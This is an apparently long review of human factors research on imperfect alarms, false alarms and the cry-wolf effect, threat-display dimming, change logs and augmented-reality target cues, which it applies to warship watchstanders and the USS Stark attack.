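Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm. Those with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students with no alarm took to notice a failure themselves. Despite their extra checking, students in the false-alarm group accepted about a third of the false alarms as real. They also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students with no alarm (a sensitivity of 2.0 against 3.0).

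False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even while it was silent, they tracked worse with the joystick than students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall, because they affect both compliance and reliance, while misses affect only reliance. One explanation they offer is that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

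The design allows a simpler explanation. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so students might well have glanced at the gauge early because they expected to have to check it soon. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but doubted it, because early glances should have made responses faster. An alarm that sounds this often is also an extreme case, and a less extreme one gave nearly the opposite result.

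### Four false alarms for every miss

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe compared an alarm that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms with one designed to give four false alarms for every miss. Both alarms were right about 75% of the time. Student pilots kept a cursor steady, as a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass within three miles. Twelve pilots used the balanced alarm in the first experiment, and twelve others used the other alarm in the second.

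The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their sensitivity in judging which aircraft were dangerous was 3.38, against 1.89 for the first group, and their tracking error was 11% lower. The cry-wolf effect was small, slowing responses by up to about a second and only in some conditions. With fewer misses to guard against, pilots could spend less time watching the traffic display.

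This is the best experimental support for the usual practice of setting thresholds low, but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. The second alarm was only slightly more sensitive than the first (1.54 against 1.33), too little to account for the gain, and the comparison is between two experiments with different pilots. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, which made it easier to judge. A watchstander with a missile a minute away has little time to wait. The researchers also warn against extending the result to very low thresholds, because about 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were real.

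In some sessions, pilots had a graded alarm, which added an amber or spoken "traffic" alert for uncertain cases to the full conflict alert. Although the calculation for the ship had suggested a clear gain, this third level brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment it made tracking about 7% worse.

The way the alerts were graded probably explains much of the disappointing result. In the first experiment, 81% of top-level alerts were real, compared with 78% of alerts from the ordinary yes-or-no alarm. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Pilots therefore had little reason to respond differently to a top-level alert than to the ordinary alarm. The middle level covered aircraft passing at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge, and was right about half the time. On the ship, by contrast, a red alert is nearly seven times as likely to be real as an alert from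 the single alarm. The experiments argue against adding levels that carry little information, but they don't rule out levels that differ more in how often their alerts are real.

### Telling operators how often the aid is wrong

If people overreact to false alarms because they don't know how often to expect them, a briefing might help. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 students who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Half of the images contained realistic simulated mines. Recognition software drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. It had a sensitivity of 2, the same as the detector in the ship example, and was right on 83 of every 100 images.

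Every student used the software at two thresholds. At the stricter one, it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines in 100 images. At the more sensitive one, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. Half of the students were told which threshold was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect. The others knew only that the software was imperfect and that its threshold could change.

Students without the briefing copied the software, reporting mines more readily when it did, although the number of mines had not changed. This is roughly the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Students who had the briefing kept their own threshold for reporting mines nearly steady and trusted the software more, but they did not find mines significantly better than the other students.

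The aid did not help either group much. Students were right on 84% of images in their second unaided session, 81% with the software's stricter setting and 82% with its more sensitive one. In the statistical analysis, they also distinguished mines from other objects less well with the sensitive setting than in that unaided session. Practice makes the comparison uncertain, because unaided accuracy rose from 70% in the first session to 84% in the second.

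The wording of the briefing may also have limited its value. The script said that false alarms occurred on 24% or 12% of trials, but those percentages counted only the images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell operators what share of alerts are real, which is what a person needs to know when an alert appears. On the ship, 1 in 190 alerts is real, and a crew that heard only this figure might stop responding, so the briefing would also have to explain why the alerts are still worth acting on.

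### Trained operators after a night without sleep

Most of these participants were students working for an hour or two. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. They analysed data from 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours. Each person searched sonar data in four sessions, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the first two sessions had no cues. In the other three, software circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The software raised false alarms and missed targets at rates similar to those of systems in service, but those rates are secret.

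Alert operators found about the same share of the main targets with cues (79.4%) as without (78.7%), and the data were about five times as likely if cueing had no effect as if it had one. Their rates of false detections were also similar. They took 103 minutes with cues and 89 without, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

Detection did not get worse overnight. In the last session, operators still found 78% of the main targets, while their false detections fell slightly and they finished 30 minutes sooner than in their first cued session. Nobody worked without cues when tired, so the experiment can't establish whether the cues helped sustain performance. Smith and colleagues think experience is the more likely reason, because trained operators in an earlier study by the same group had kept up their performance overnight without cues.

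Fatigue may have affected the operators' judgment of their own work. Their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct ones stayed the same. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so misplaced confidence can waste resources. The operators' trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. They had seen more of the software's errors by then, so the design can't separate the effects of lost sleep and repeated use.

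Yet the operators kept using the cues at the same rate, accepting about 80% of the correct circles and about a quarter of the incorrect ones in every session. They would have seemed to be using the software less if only their trust had been surveyed.

### When people keep responding

Some studies find little or no cry-wolf effect. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, describes an experiment in which 60 students operated a simulated mining drill. They earned three points a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box, and could earn another 100 by sending off a full cart. The cart was in a hidden window, and a tone sounded when the software judged it to be full. The software was equally sensitive for all four groups, but each group had a different alert threshold. The strictest threshold caught 67% of full carts with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the most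 permissive caught 91% with a rate of 15%.

The students answered about 97% of the tones. Neither this rate nor their speed differed significantly between groups. Zuniga and colleagues point out that students gave up almost nothing by checking. If a look at the cart took two seconds, a student gave up 6 points for the chance of 100, so it was worth looking whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%. The tones were right more than half the time, so the students were sensible to answer all of them.

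*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined 495 alerts of possible collisions during real work at US air traffic control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored more true alerts or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Because they were already watching the traffic, they could tell at once whether an alert mattered.

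Recent driving experiments have had mixed results. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* tested 80 drivers in a simulator, giving each three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of which was false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the vehicle by an average of 8.5 seconds when the next alert was true. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed it by 1.6 seconds. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true alert and one false one, the delays were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, and the order no longer made a significant difference. One false alarm was therefore enough to slow drivers' responses, but one true alert removed much of the added delay.

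The other 2026 experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, gives stronger support to the cry-wolf effect. In the first part, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips that all contained a hazard. Beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards and helped drivers locate them faster, even when the beep came slightly late. In the second part, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 48 other drivers heard beeps that were right either 80% or 50% of the time. Neither group responded to hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them.

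The paper attributes the lost benefit mainly to false alarms, of which every driver in the second part heard at least 20. But hazards had also become half as common, which by itself makes people slower to respond. The drivers detected about 93% of hazards anyway, which left little room for beeps to improve accuracy. Several simulator studies with eight or fewer false alarms found steady compliance, and the paper suggests that people may tolerate a certain number per session. That number can't be the same for everyone, since three false alarms were enough to delay the busy drone pilots.

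Studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also found that drivers keep complying more with alarms when they can see a plausible reason for them, even if no danger follows. An example would be a warning about a pedestrian who stops at the kerb. Showing a ship's watchstander which cues triggered an alert might have a similar benefit, though none of these experiments tested it.

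### The 70% crossover and the base rate

In 2005 Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments. Chen and Terrence quote their conclusion that an aid less than 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Later experiments fit this threshold only loosely.

All the imperfect aids in the drone and gauge experiments were right 60% of the time, which is below the crossover, so they should have done harm. Both drone alarms did harm under a heavy workload, but they cut response times by more than half under a light one. In the gauge experiment, people did worse with the false-alarm-prone alarm than with no aid, while the miss-prone alarm made no significant difference. Aids above the crossover should have helped, but neither the mine-hunting software, which was right 83% of the time, nor the better driving beeps, which were right 80% of the time, improved detection. Wickens and Colcombe add that people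 may keep depending on an aid below the crossover even when they would do better to ignore it.

More fundamentally, the share of correct answers is a poor measure of an alerting system when threats are rare. The ship's midpoint threshold classifies 84% of contacts correctly, well above the crossover, but almost all of its alerts are false. The share of alerts that are real is more useful to operators, and it differs between the laboratory and the ship.

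| Task and aid | Aid's accuracy | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Tank gunner, false-alarm-prone | 60% | 56% |
| Gauge and joystick, false-alarm-prone | 60% | 56% |
| Drone gauges, false-alarm-prone | 60% | 75% |
| Cockpit traffic, more false alarms | 75% | About 70% |
| Mine-hunting sonar, sensitive setting | 83% | 79% |
| Road hazards, better beeps | 80% | 80% |
| Ship example, midpoint threshold | 84% | 0.5% |

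Even the worst alarm in these experiments was right more than 100 times as often as the ship's alarm. The finding that pilots do well with four false alarms per miss therefore can't serve as a rule for the ship. The ship's midpoint alarm gives about 1,000 false alarms per missed threat, and matching the cockpit ratio would require a much stricter threshold or a far better detector.

### Workload, checking and the person at the console

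Workload explains some of the conflict between the experiments' results. The drone pilots showed a severe cry-wolf effect when they were busy and almost none when they weren't. An operator with time to spare can check every alert, even from a system that often gives false alarms.

How easily people can check an alert matters as much. The mining students needed one click, and air traffic controllers already knew where the aircraft were. The students with the gauge had to do arithmetic while steering, and their responses slowed the most relative to those of people with no aid. But false alarms can put people off only if they recognise them as false. The mine-hunting students had no feedback during the main sessions and little skill at telling a mine from a rock, so they may have mistaken many false alarms for correct detections, which could be why they copied the software. A watchstander may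 likewise never learn whether a contact that turned away was hostile.

Averages can also mislead because some people don't adjust their responses at all. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* mentions an earlier experiment in which about 10% of participants answered either every alarm or none. Those who explained this choice said it left them the most attention for their main task. An average compliance of 50% could therefore mean that everyone in a crew answers half the alerts, or that half the crew answers all of them and the other half answers none. The ship usually has only one person at the console, so in the second case its safety depends on who is on watch.

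A warship also moves between very different conditions. Operators have time to check alerts on a quiet watch, when nearly all of them are false, but are busy during a raid, when many more are real and checking is hard. The experiments suggest that a habit of slow responses, learned over weeks of quiet watches, would do the most harm in the first minutes of an attack. If the crew survived the threat behind the first true alert, that alert might restore compliance, as it did for the drivers.

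### Rare threats, novices and low stakes

Experimenters make targets common because they need enough responses to measure. In most of these experiments, about half of the events were real. The seabed study came closest to a real search, with ten targets, five of them the main type, in a session of up to three hours. Yet Smith and colleagues note that operators at sea often search a whole set of data without finding a threat. People who expect a target stay alert for it, so experiments with frequent targets probably overstate how many rare targets a person would catch.

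The sessions are also short. The students in Chen and Terrence's study trained for about two and a half hours and then worked for about one. No participant used an alarm for months, discussed it with colleagues, or learned how to silence it. With experience, operators may recognise false alarms faster and so respond more selectively, or they may lose patience with a system that wastes their time.

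The participants also faced no serious consequences. The student pilots and the students with the gauge earned about $9 an hour, and a missed failure cost them at most a bonus. A watchstander might check every alert for fear of letting a missile through, or hesitate for fear of shooting down an airliner, and experimenters can't ethically reproduce those stakes.

None of these experiments measured compliance with an alarm that is right once in 190 times, so it is unknown whether a crew would act on 40% of such alerts. A navy could test this by adding simulated threats to ordinary training watches and recording how crews respond. Each simulated threat would raise the share of alerts that are correct, so they would have to be rare and the trial would take months. But it would measure working crews at their own consoles while they do their usual other work.

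## Display experiments on highlighting threats and dimming the rest

A designer can make a dangerous contact more noticeable without adding an alarm by dimming the harmless ones. If 35 of the 40 symbols on the air-defence console fade to grey, the other five stand out without a horn or a flashing light, and the watchstander can turn to them once the radio call is over. The software still makes errors. A false alarm leaves a harmless aircraft at full brightness, which takes a glance to check, but a miss leaves a missile in faint grey, which could be worse than having no aid.

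### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested automatic dimming with 27 experienced US Navy users. In a realistic simulation, the users monitored a crowded airspace and took defensive action against aircraft that posed a significant threat. An algorithm continuously rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Its rules were fairly simple because it only had to guide the users' eyes and left the decision to them.

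Responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier with dimming than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was greatest for threats away from the centre of the screen. St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) add that dimming increased the attention users gave to threats, in a conference paper of the same title about the experiment. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

The users spot-checked the algorithm's ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. The algorithm's mistakes therefore seem to have changed few of their judgements, and the gain was in speed, not in recognising more threats. That is a good result for a fallible algorithm, but it came from experienced users who were suspicious of it. Officers who had seen it get the ratings right for six months might stop checking.

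Dimming also requires a threshold. In *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation*, Feher describes a comparison of a standard display with two dimming displays, one with a medium threshold and one with a high threshold. If the software dims everything below the threshold, a higher threshold reduces clutter more but makes it more likely that a real threat will be dimmed.

A simple model of visual search shows how much such an error might cost. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use it for people who inspect items one at a time. On average, they find the target after inspecting half of the other items:

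search time = *a* + *nT*/2

Here *n* is the number of harmless items, *T* is the time to reject one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. Warden and colleagues used an earlier experiment with objects placed around a room to estimate *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds.

If the same figures held for a screen with one threat and 50 harmless aircraft, an unaided search would take about 12.9 seconds. If the software dimmed 40 of the harmless aircraft and the watchstander checked the bright symbols first, the search would take about 6.3 seconds. If the software had dimmed the threat as well, the watchstander would check all 10 bright symbols and then, on average, half of the dim ones, taking 14.5 seconds. Correct dimming would therefore save more than six seconds, while dimming the threat by mistake would add less than two. But this assumes that the watchstander goes on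 to the dim symbols, and one who stops after the bright ones would miss a dimmed threat entirely.

Removing the symbols would rule out that second search. *FocusAdapt* (2026) studied how much clutter people should see through a headset while they arrange a room or assemble blocks. Reducing clutter lowered mental demand and the time people took, and clearing only part of it also helped. But participants wanted to control what disappeared and to keep some objects they didn't need for the task, because those objects provided context or had another use. A warship's display should at most dim an airliner, because the airliner becomes relevant if the crew fires a missile in its direction.

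### A log of what changed

Dimming shows the current situation, but a watchstander returning from a radio call also needs to know what has changed. People are prone to change blindness, which means they overlook even a large change if a brief interruption hides the moment it happens. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) report that people monitoring a simulated airspace without an aid missed 30% of significant changes while watching and as many as 48% of those that happened during interruptions.

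Those figures come from an experiment in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005). The researchers recruited 35 members of the public and assigned each person one of five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft coming within 50 miles of the ship or suddenly losing altitude. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

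The table combines the paper's results with detection rates from Smallman and St. John's review, *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*.

| Display | What it adds to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | About 60% of changes reported; 23 seconds per change after an interruption |
| Instant replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | About 60% reported; 32 seconds per change after an interruption |
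| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay | Nearly 80% reported |
| Markers alone | Red triangles that stay until the user reports the change | Few changes missed, but the most errors about what had changed |
| Change log | A table listing the time, aircraft and type of change | 100% reported; 10 seconds per change after an interruption; the fewest errors |

Markers showed people which aircraft had changed but not how. The log showed both, and selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. Replay took up time and required people to spot the changes at high speed. People with the basic version still replayed the action more than 30 times in each scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and they used replay as much in the last scenario as in the first. Liking a display is therefore poor evidence that it works, and this includes the preference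 for dimming among 25 Navy users.

An earlier experiment by the same group, with undergraduates, compared the log with alerts on the map. Students without an aid correctly identified only 34% of critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. Adding a plain table of changes helped, but also circling each changed aircraft in red brought no further improvement, probably because the circles cluttered the map and all looked alike. With 40 aircraft on the screen, students with the linked log identified changes 80% faster than those with no aid and 40% faster than those with circles.

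These are large effects, but the test favoured the log. The software detected every change that participants had to report, so people with the log could get a perfect score by working through the list. A ship's software would also log trivial changes and miss some important ones, and the watchstander would have to judge which entries mattered. The same group invented the log and ran the experiments. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because only about seven people used each display.

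The log also made a soft "pop" for each new entry. With 36 changes in 15 minutes, that is 24 pops every ten minutes, more than twice the rate that counts as an alarm flood in a refinery. A pop is much easier to ignore than a horn, but nobody tested whether people would still notice it after four hours.

St. John and Smallman advise designers to keep notifications unobtrusive and to put details on the map only when the user asks for them. But they found that when people supervised a simulated mission, showing new messages on the map immediately worked better than making people select them from a list. They suggest that extra clutter may be acceptable right after an interruption, when the user's main task is catching up, but not during ordinary monitoring.

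### The Army's advice on marking targets

An augmented-reality headset overlays computer graphics on a soldier's view of the real scene. AiTR software usually draws a box around each possible target. *Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations* (Larkin, Geuss and colleagues, 2020) sets out the US Army Research Laboratory's objections to this method. If the software is unsure about someone, the box may keep switching between "threat" and "no threat", and the flicker draws attention. A box around someone who is certainly harmless may also be more conspicuous than one around a doubtful but real threat.

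They propose putting a soft glow around every person the software detects and brightening it gradually as the estimated probability of a threat rises. Five of their seven recommendations concern the display, and they cite different kinds of evidence for these five.

| Recommendation | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| Show threat on a continuous scale | Visual search experiments in which soft highlights did better than hard outlines |
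| Mark the target itself instead of drawing a box around it | Theory and basic research on visual memory |
| Build the software's confidence into the highlight | Studies in other fields in which information about uncertainty improved decisions |
| Use yellow | Two experiments in indoor target-recognition simulators |
| Change the highlight gradually | Basic experiments in which sudden changes captured attention |

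Only the advice on colour is based directly on simulated target recognition, and Larkin and colleagues call it a starting point that needs testing in natural light. They also warn that people misread graphics that show uncertainty. On hurricane maps, the cone widens along the storm's path because forecasters are less sure where the storm will go, but many people think it means the storm will grow. Soldiers could likewise think a brighter glow means a target is closer or better armed.

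Their other two recommendations are for researchers. Tests should include people whose threat status changes, for example because they hide or draw a weapon. Tests should also include targets the software misses and harmless people it marks as threats.

### Glows, boxes and threat estimates in a headset

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested two kinds of highlight, a soft glow and a box, with active-duty soldiers. They analysed data from 40 men, who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the checkpoint among civilians, and the soldier had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The researchers blended the two sides' patterns, so some uniforms were easy to classify and others nearly impossible. The soldiers also had to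 report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window.

Each soldier did 24 trials with yellow boxes, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 with no marking. The marking showed where the figure was but not whether it was a friend or an enemy. To imitate the errors of imperfect software, the researchers also marked about a third of the civilians.

Neither marking helped the soldiers look at the approaching figure sooner or classify it more accurately. With boxes, they let it come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres with no marking. They rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 with no marking, and some complained that the glow hurt their eyes. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and this may have made it flicker. A smoother glow might have been less irritating.

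The soldiers also hardly needed the markings to find the figure, because it could appear in only four places. This glow did not vary with the software's confidence, so the experiment did not test the main reason for recommending a glow.

After this result, Gardony and colleagues suggested displaying uncertainty next to an ordinary box, contrary to the Army laboratory's advice to build it into the highlight. Gardony, Whitig and Okano then tested that arrangement in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024). They recruited 36 soldiers for a similar task and analysed data from 29. In one condition, soldiers saw only the box. In the other two, they also saw the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy, shown as a bar that filled up in one condition and as a row of ten dots in the other. The estimate changed ten times a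 second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The estimates did not make the soldiers more accurate overall, but they seemed to change decisions about figures that wore a clear uniform and started far away. With the box alone, 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" judgments about these figures were wrong, compared with 33% with the dots. The paper reports 39% for the bar, but gives an uncertainty range of 1% to 22%, which excludes 39%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. The error rate for "friendly" judgments stayed between 37% and 39%.

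Gardony and colleagues interpret this to mean that soldiers trust the software more when they cannot see well. If so, the result is worrying, because a wrong "enemy" judgment means a soldier has mistaken a friend for an enemy, and the estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away. But the evidence for an increase is weak, because the uncertainty ranges for the box (6% to 34%) and the dots (20% to 47%) overlap widely.

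Time pressure may have mattered more than the display. In the second study, the researchers awarded points and introduced a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. The average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in the first study to 3.3 seconds in the second, and errors on the clearest uniforms rose from about 7% to 27%. Other details of the task also changed, so the comparison is rough. A programming error prevented the researchers from analysing response times within the second study, so they could not determine whether the estimates helped soldiers decide faster.

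### What a cue hides

A cue that directs attention to one place takes it away from others. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers searched for targets with cues that were right 85% of the time. The cues appeared either on a handheld screen or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped soldiers more than the handheld cue when it was right, but hindered them more when it pointed to a non-target. Soldiers with the headset also detected fewer of the high-priority threats that had no cue, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

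Warden and colleagues had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects. A headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it. For one group, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map were more effective than the picture overall. But when the cues were wrong, people were more likely to accept the most effective type of cue without looking carefully at the object.

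Tunnelling can also make people stop searching too soon. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which doctors reading medical scans stopped searching early after software had marked something, especially when disease was rare. A watchstander could similarly stop searching after dealing with the one bright symbol on the screen.

An average detection rate can hide a drop in detection of the threats that the software doesn't mark. In a hypothetical example, people find 70% of threats without cues. With cues, they find 90% of the threats that the software marks and 40% of those that it doesn't. If the software marks 80% of threats, people find 80% overall, which looks like a clear improvement, but they are less likely to find each unmarked threat than they would be without cues. If it marks fewer than 60%, they do worse overall than they would without cues. An enemy who learns which threats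 the software fails to mark can push the share below 60%, so researchers should always report detection of cued and uncued targets separately.

The 2022 headset study looked for tunnelling and found little. Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and neither marking significantly changed the overall rate. But the task was too easy to reveal much, because a civilian appeared in about 80% of trials and kept moving. With the glow, soldiers reported 90% of civilians who appeared at random times but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, which is a possible sign of tunnelling.

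Showing the software's confidence may reduce tunnelling. Gardony and colleagues cite research on medical scans in which graded marks caused less tunnelling than all-or-nothing ones. Nobody has shown the same effect in soldiers choosing targets.

### Touch, sound and cues that follow the eyes

A vibration, like a sound, can reach operators wherever they are looking. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) cites two studies in which a vibrating vest or belt improved performance in complex tasks, but also evidence that people misread where a vibration is or what it means. On a ship, a vibration could reasonably mean "look at the screen", with the display showing which contact needs attention. A busy watchstander who had to tell six vibration patterns apart would be likely to make mistakes.

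Sound can be continuous rather than a separate alarm for each event. St. John and Smallman describe a system for anaesthetists that turns a patient's data into background sound, so the doctor can hear a change while doing something else. A similar sound for the overall threat level might suit a ship, but it would compete with radio traffic.

Jei and colleagues tried to avoid unnecessary cues by tracking where people looked. Their 25 participants, mostly students with some military training, commanded a simulated mission in which three drones protected a convoy. The software showed a message or a flashing red box only if the commander had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. In principle, this removes alerts that tell operators what they already know.

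The students scored higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the gain was clear only among those who did the run without cues first. Practice probably explains this difference, since it would add to the benefit of the cues for students who had them second and offset it for those who had them first. About half the students did each order, so practice should largely cancel out in the overall comparison, which leaves some evidence that the cues helped. However, the cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption, and 88% of the students said they had not noticed them. The cues might still have worked unnoticed, but the students' not noticing them makes it harder to be sure why the scores rose.

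Eye tracking is also limited because people can look straight at something without noticing it. In a well-known experiment, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Software that treated a glance as proof of awareness would withhold the cue from an operator who had looked at a threat without noticing it.

The choice of what to highlight may matter more than the method of highlighting. Jei and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues that compared two highlighting aids on military images. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the important elements better with the second aid, although it highlighted fewer things. A ship's software could highlight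 only the most relevant contacts if it ranked them well.

### Rare threats and long watches

As in the alarm experiments, participants had something to find every few seconds or minutes. People using the change log had a change to report every 25 seconds on average, and a figure in uniform approached the checkpoint on every trial. Students worked on the convoy missions for less than an hour, whereas a watchstander may stand four-hour watches for months without an attack.

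Dimming could work quite differently under those conditions. On most watches, the software would correctly dim nearly every symbol, and crews who checked the dim ones would find no threats. They might then stop spot-checking, the habit that protected the Navy users from the algorithm's mistakes. If a navy added simulated threats to training watches to test compliance with alarms, it could also have the software wrongly dim some of them, and compare how soon crews find these with how soon they find the same threats on an ordinary display.

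Researchers also have yet to test dimming against an opponent who knows how it works. The software dims aircraft that behave like harmless ones, so an attacking aircraft that flew along an air lane at an airliner's height and speed might appear as a faint symbol until it turned towards the ship. The display would then have to brighten the symbol conspicuously enough for a watchstander busy with something else to notice, so the designer would still have to choose an alarm.

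## Investigations of the missed attacks on USS Stark and Tower 22

In two attacks on American forces, the people on watch had about four minutes between the best sign of danger and the first explosion, and reacted too late. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. On 28 January 2024, a militia's attack drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Investigators reconstructed both attacks almost minute by minute. Their investigations cover working crews whose own lives were at stake, which no experiment can do, but each describes a single night.

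### Eleven minutes aboard USS Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released a heavily redacted copy, and a U.S. Naval Institute article adds some detail about what the sensors detected.

Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack ships. At about 20:00, an American radar plane warned the Stark that one of them was on its way, and another US ship then relayed its position every few minutes. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the watch to track it closely. At 20:55 he asked why the ship's own radar did not show it. An operator changed the radar's range setting, and by 20:58 the aircraft had appeared, 70 miles away. Brindel had gone to his cabin by then, and nobody told him. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, was in charge of the combat information centre, the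 room where the crew tracks contacts and controls the weapons.

| Time | Sign of danger | How it reached the crew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Aircraft due to pass within 4 miles; its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds | Spoken report; signal at the electronic-warfare console | Moncrief waits |
| 21:03 | Aircraft 43 miles away | Symbol on the radar display | A petty officer asks to radio a warning; Moncrief says, "No, wait" |
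| 21:05 | Aircraft turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Change in the symbol's path | Nobody notices |
| 21:07 | First missile launched at 22.5 miles | Bright light on the horizon | A lookout reports a surface contact; Moncrief notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Second missile launched; radar locks on again for 7 to 10 seconds | Sound at the electronic-warfare console | The crew radios the aircraft twice and arms the decoy launchers |
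| 21:09 | Missile in sight | Lookout's shout over a telephone circuit | The message reaches the room but not Moncrief; the first missile hits |

The aircraft's turn at 21:05 was the best sign of an attack but also the least noticeable, because someone had to compare the aircraft's latest positions with earlier ones to see that it was now closing on an almost constant bearing. The ship's automatic detection and tracking system was out of order, and Sharp's released findings mention no alert about the turn.

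The crew was attending to other things. Between 21:00 and 21:04, an operator twice told the bridge about a surface contact that turned out not to exist. The executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, had come in to discuss administrative matters and was sitting at the weapons control console when an ensign needed it. The technician who operated the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles about a mile away, had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling Moncrief. At 21:09 an officer was radioing headquarters that "we have been locked-on to twice" when the transmission broke off.

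### The missile alarm that was switched off

The Stark's SLQ-32 receiver detected radar signals and compared them with a library of known types. It gave the operator the type of radar and its direction, but not its distance. If it identified the radar in an Exocet's nose, it could show a missile symbol on the screen and sound an alarm.

The main operator had turned off the alarm's sound. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he later explained that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. That work mattered because his console was where the crew picked up the aircraft's radar locking on. Silencing the alarm let him concentrate on signals that needed judgement, but it also meant he could miss a missile warning if he wasn't looking at the screen when the symbol appeared. The Naval Institute suggests that answering a question from Moncrief may have distracted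 him at the wrong moment.

This resembles the trawler whose crew disabled a flood alarm that kept waking them. The investigations don't establish how often the Stark's alarm had sounded before, or how many of those alerts were wrong. Iraq had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf in the previous nine months, so some of the alerts could have been accurate detections of missiles aimed at other ships. The operator's explanation supports the idea that frequent alarms lead people to silence them, but we can't tell from it how many alarms that takes.

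The Naval Institute doesn't say which investigation recorded his explanation. The released parts of Sharp's findings don't mention the silenced alarm, but the Navy blacked out many of the findings and all of Sharp's opinions.

The Phalanx might have given a second alarm. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* thought its radar should have warned the crew even in manual mode. Sharp later found that the gun had been in standby throughout the attack. Brindel had told reporters he kept it out of automatic mode so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships. Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based largely on a book about the attack, objects that the gun's range was only about 1,500 yards, so it could not have hit an aircraft 15 miles away. The crew had therefore given up one possible warning to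 avoid distraction and another to avoid an accidental shooting.

### Did the sensors detect the missiles?

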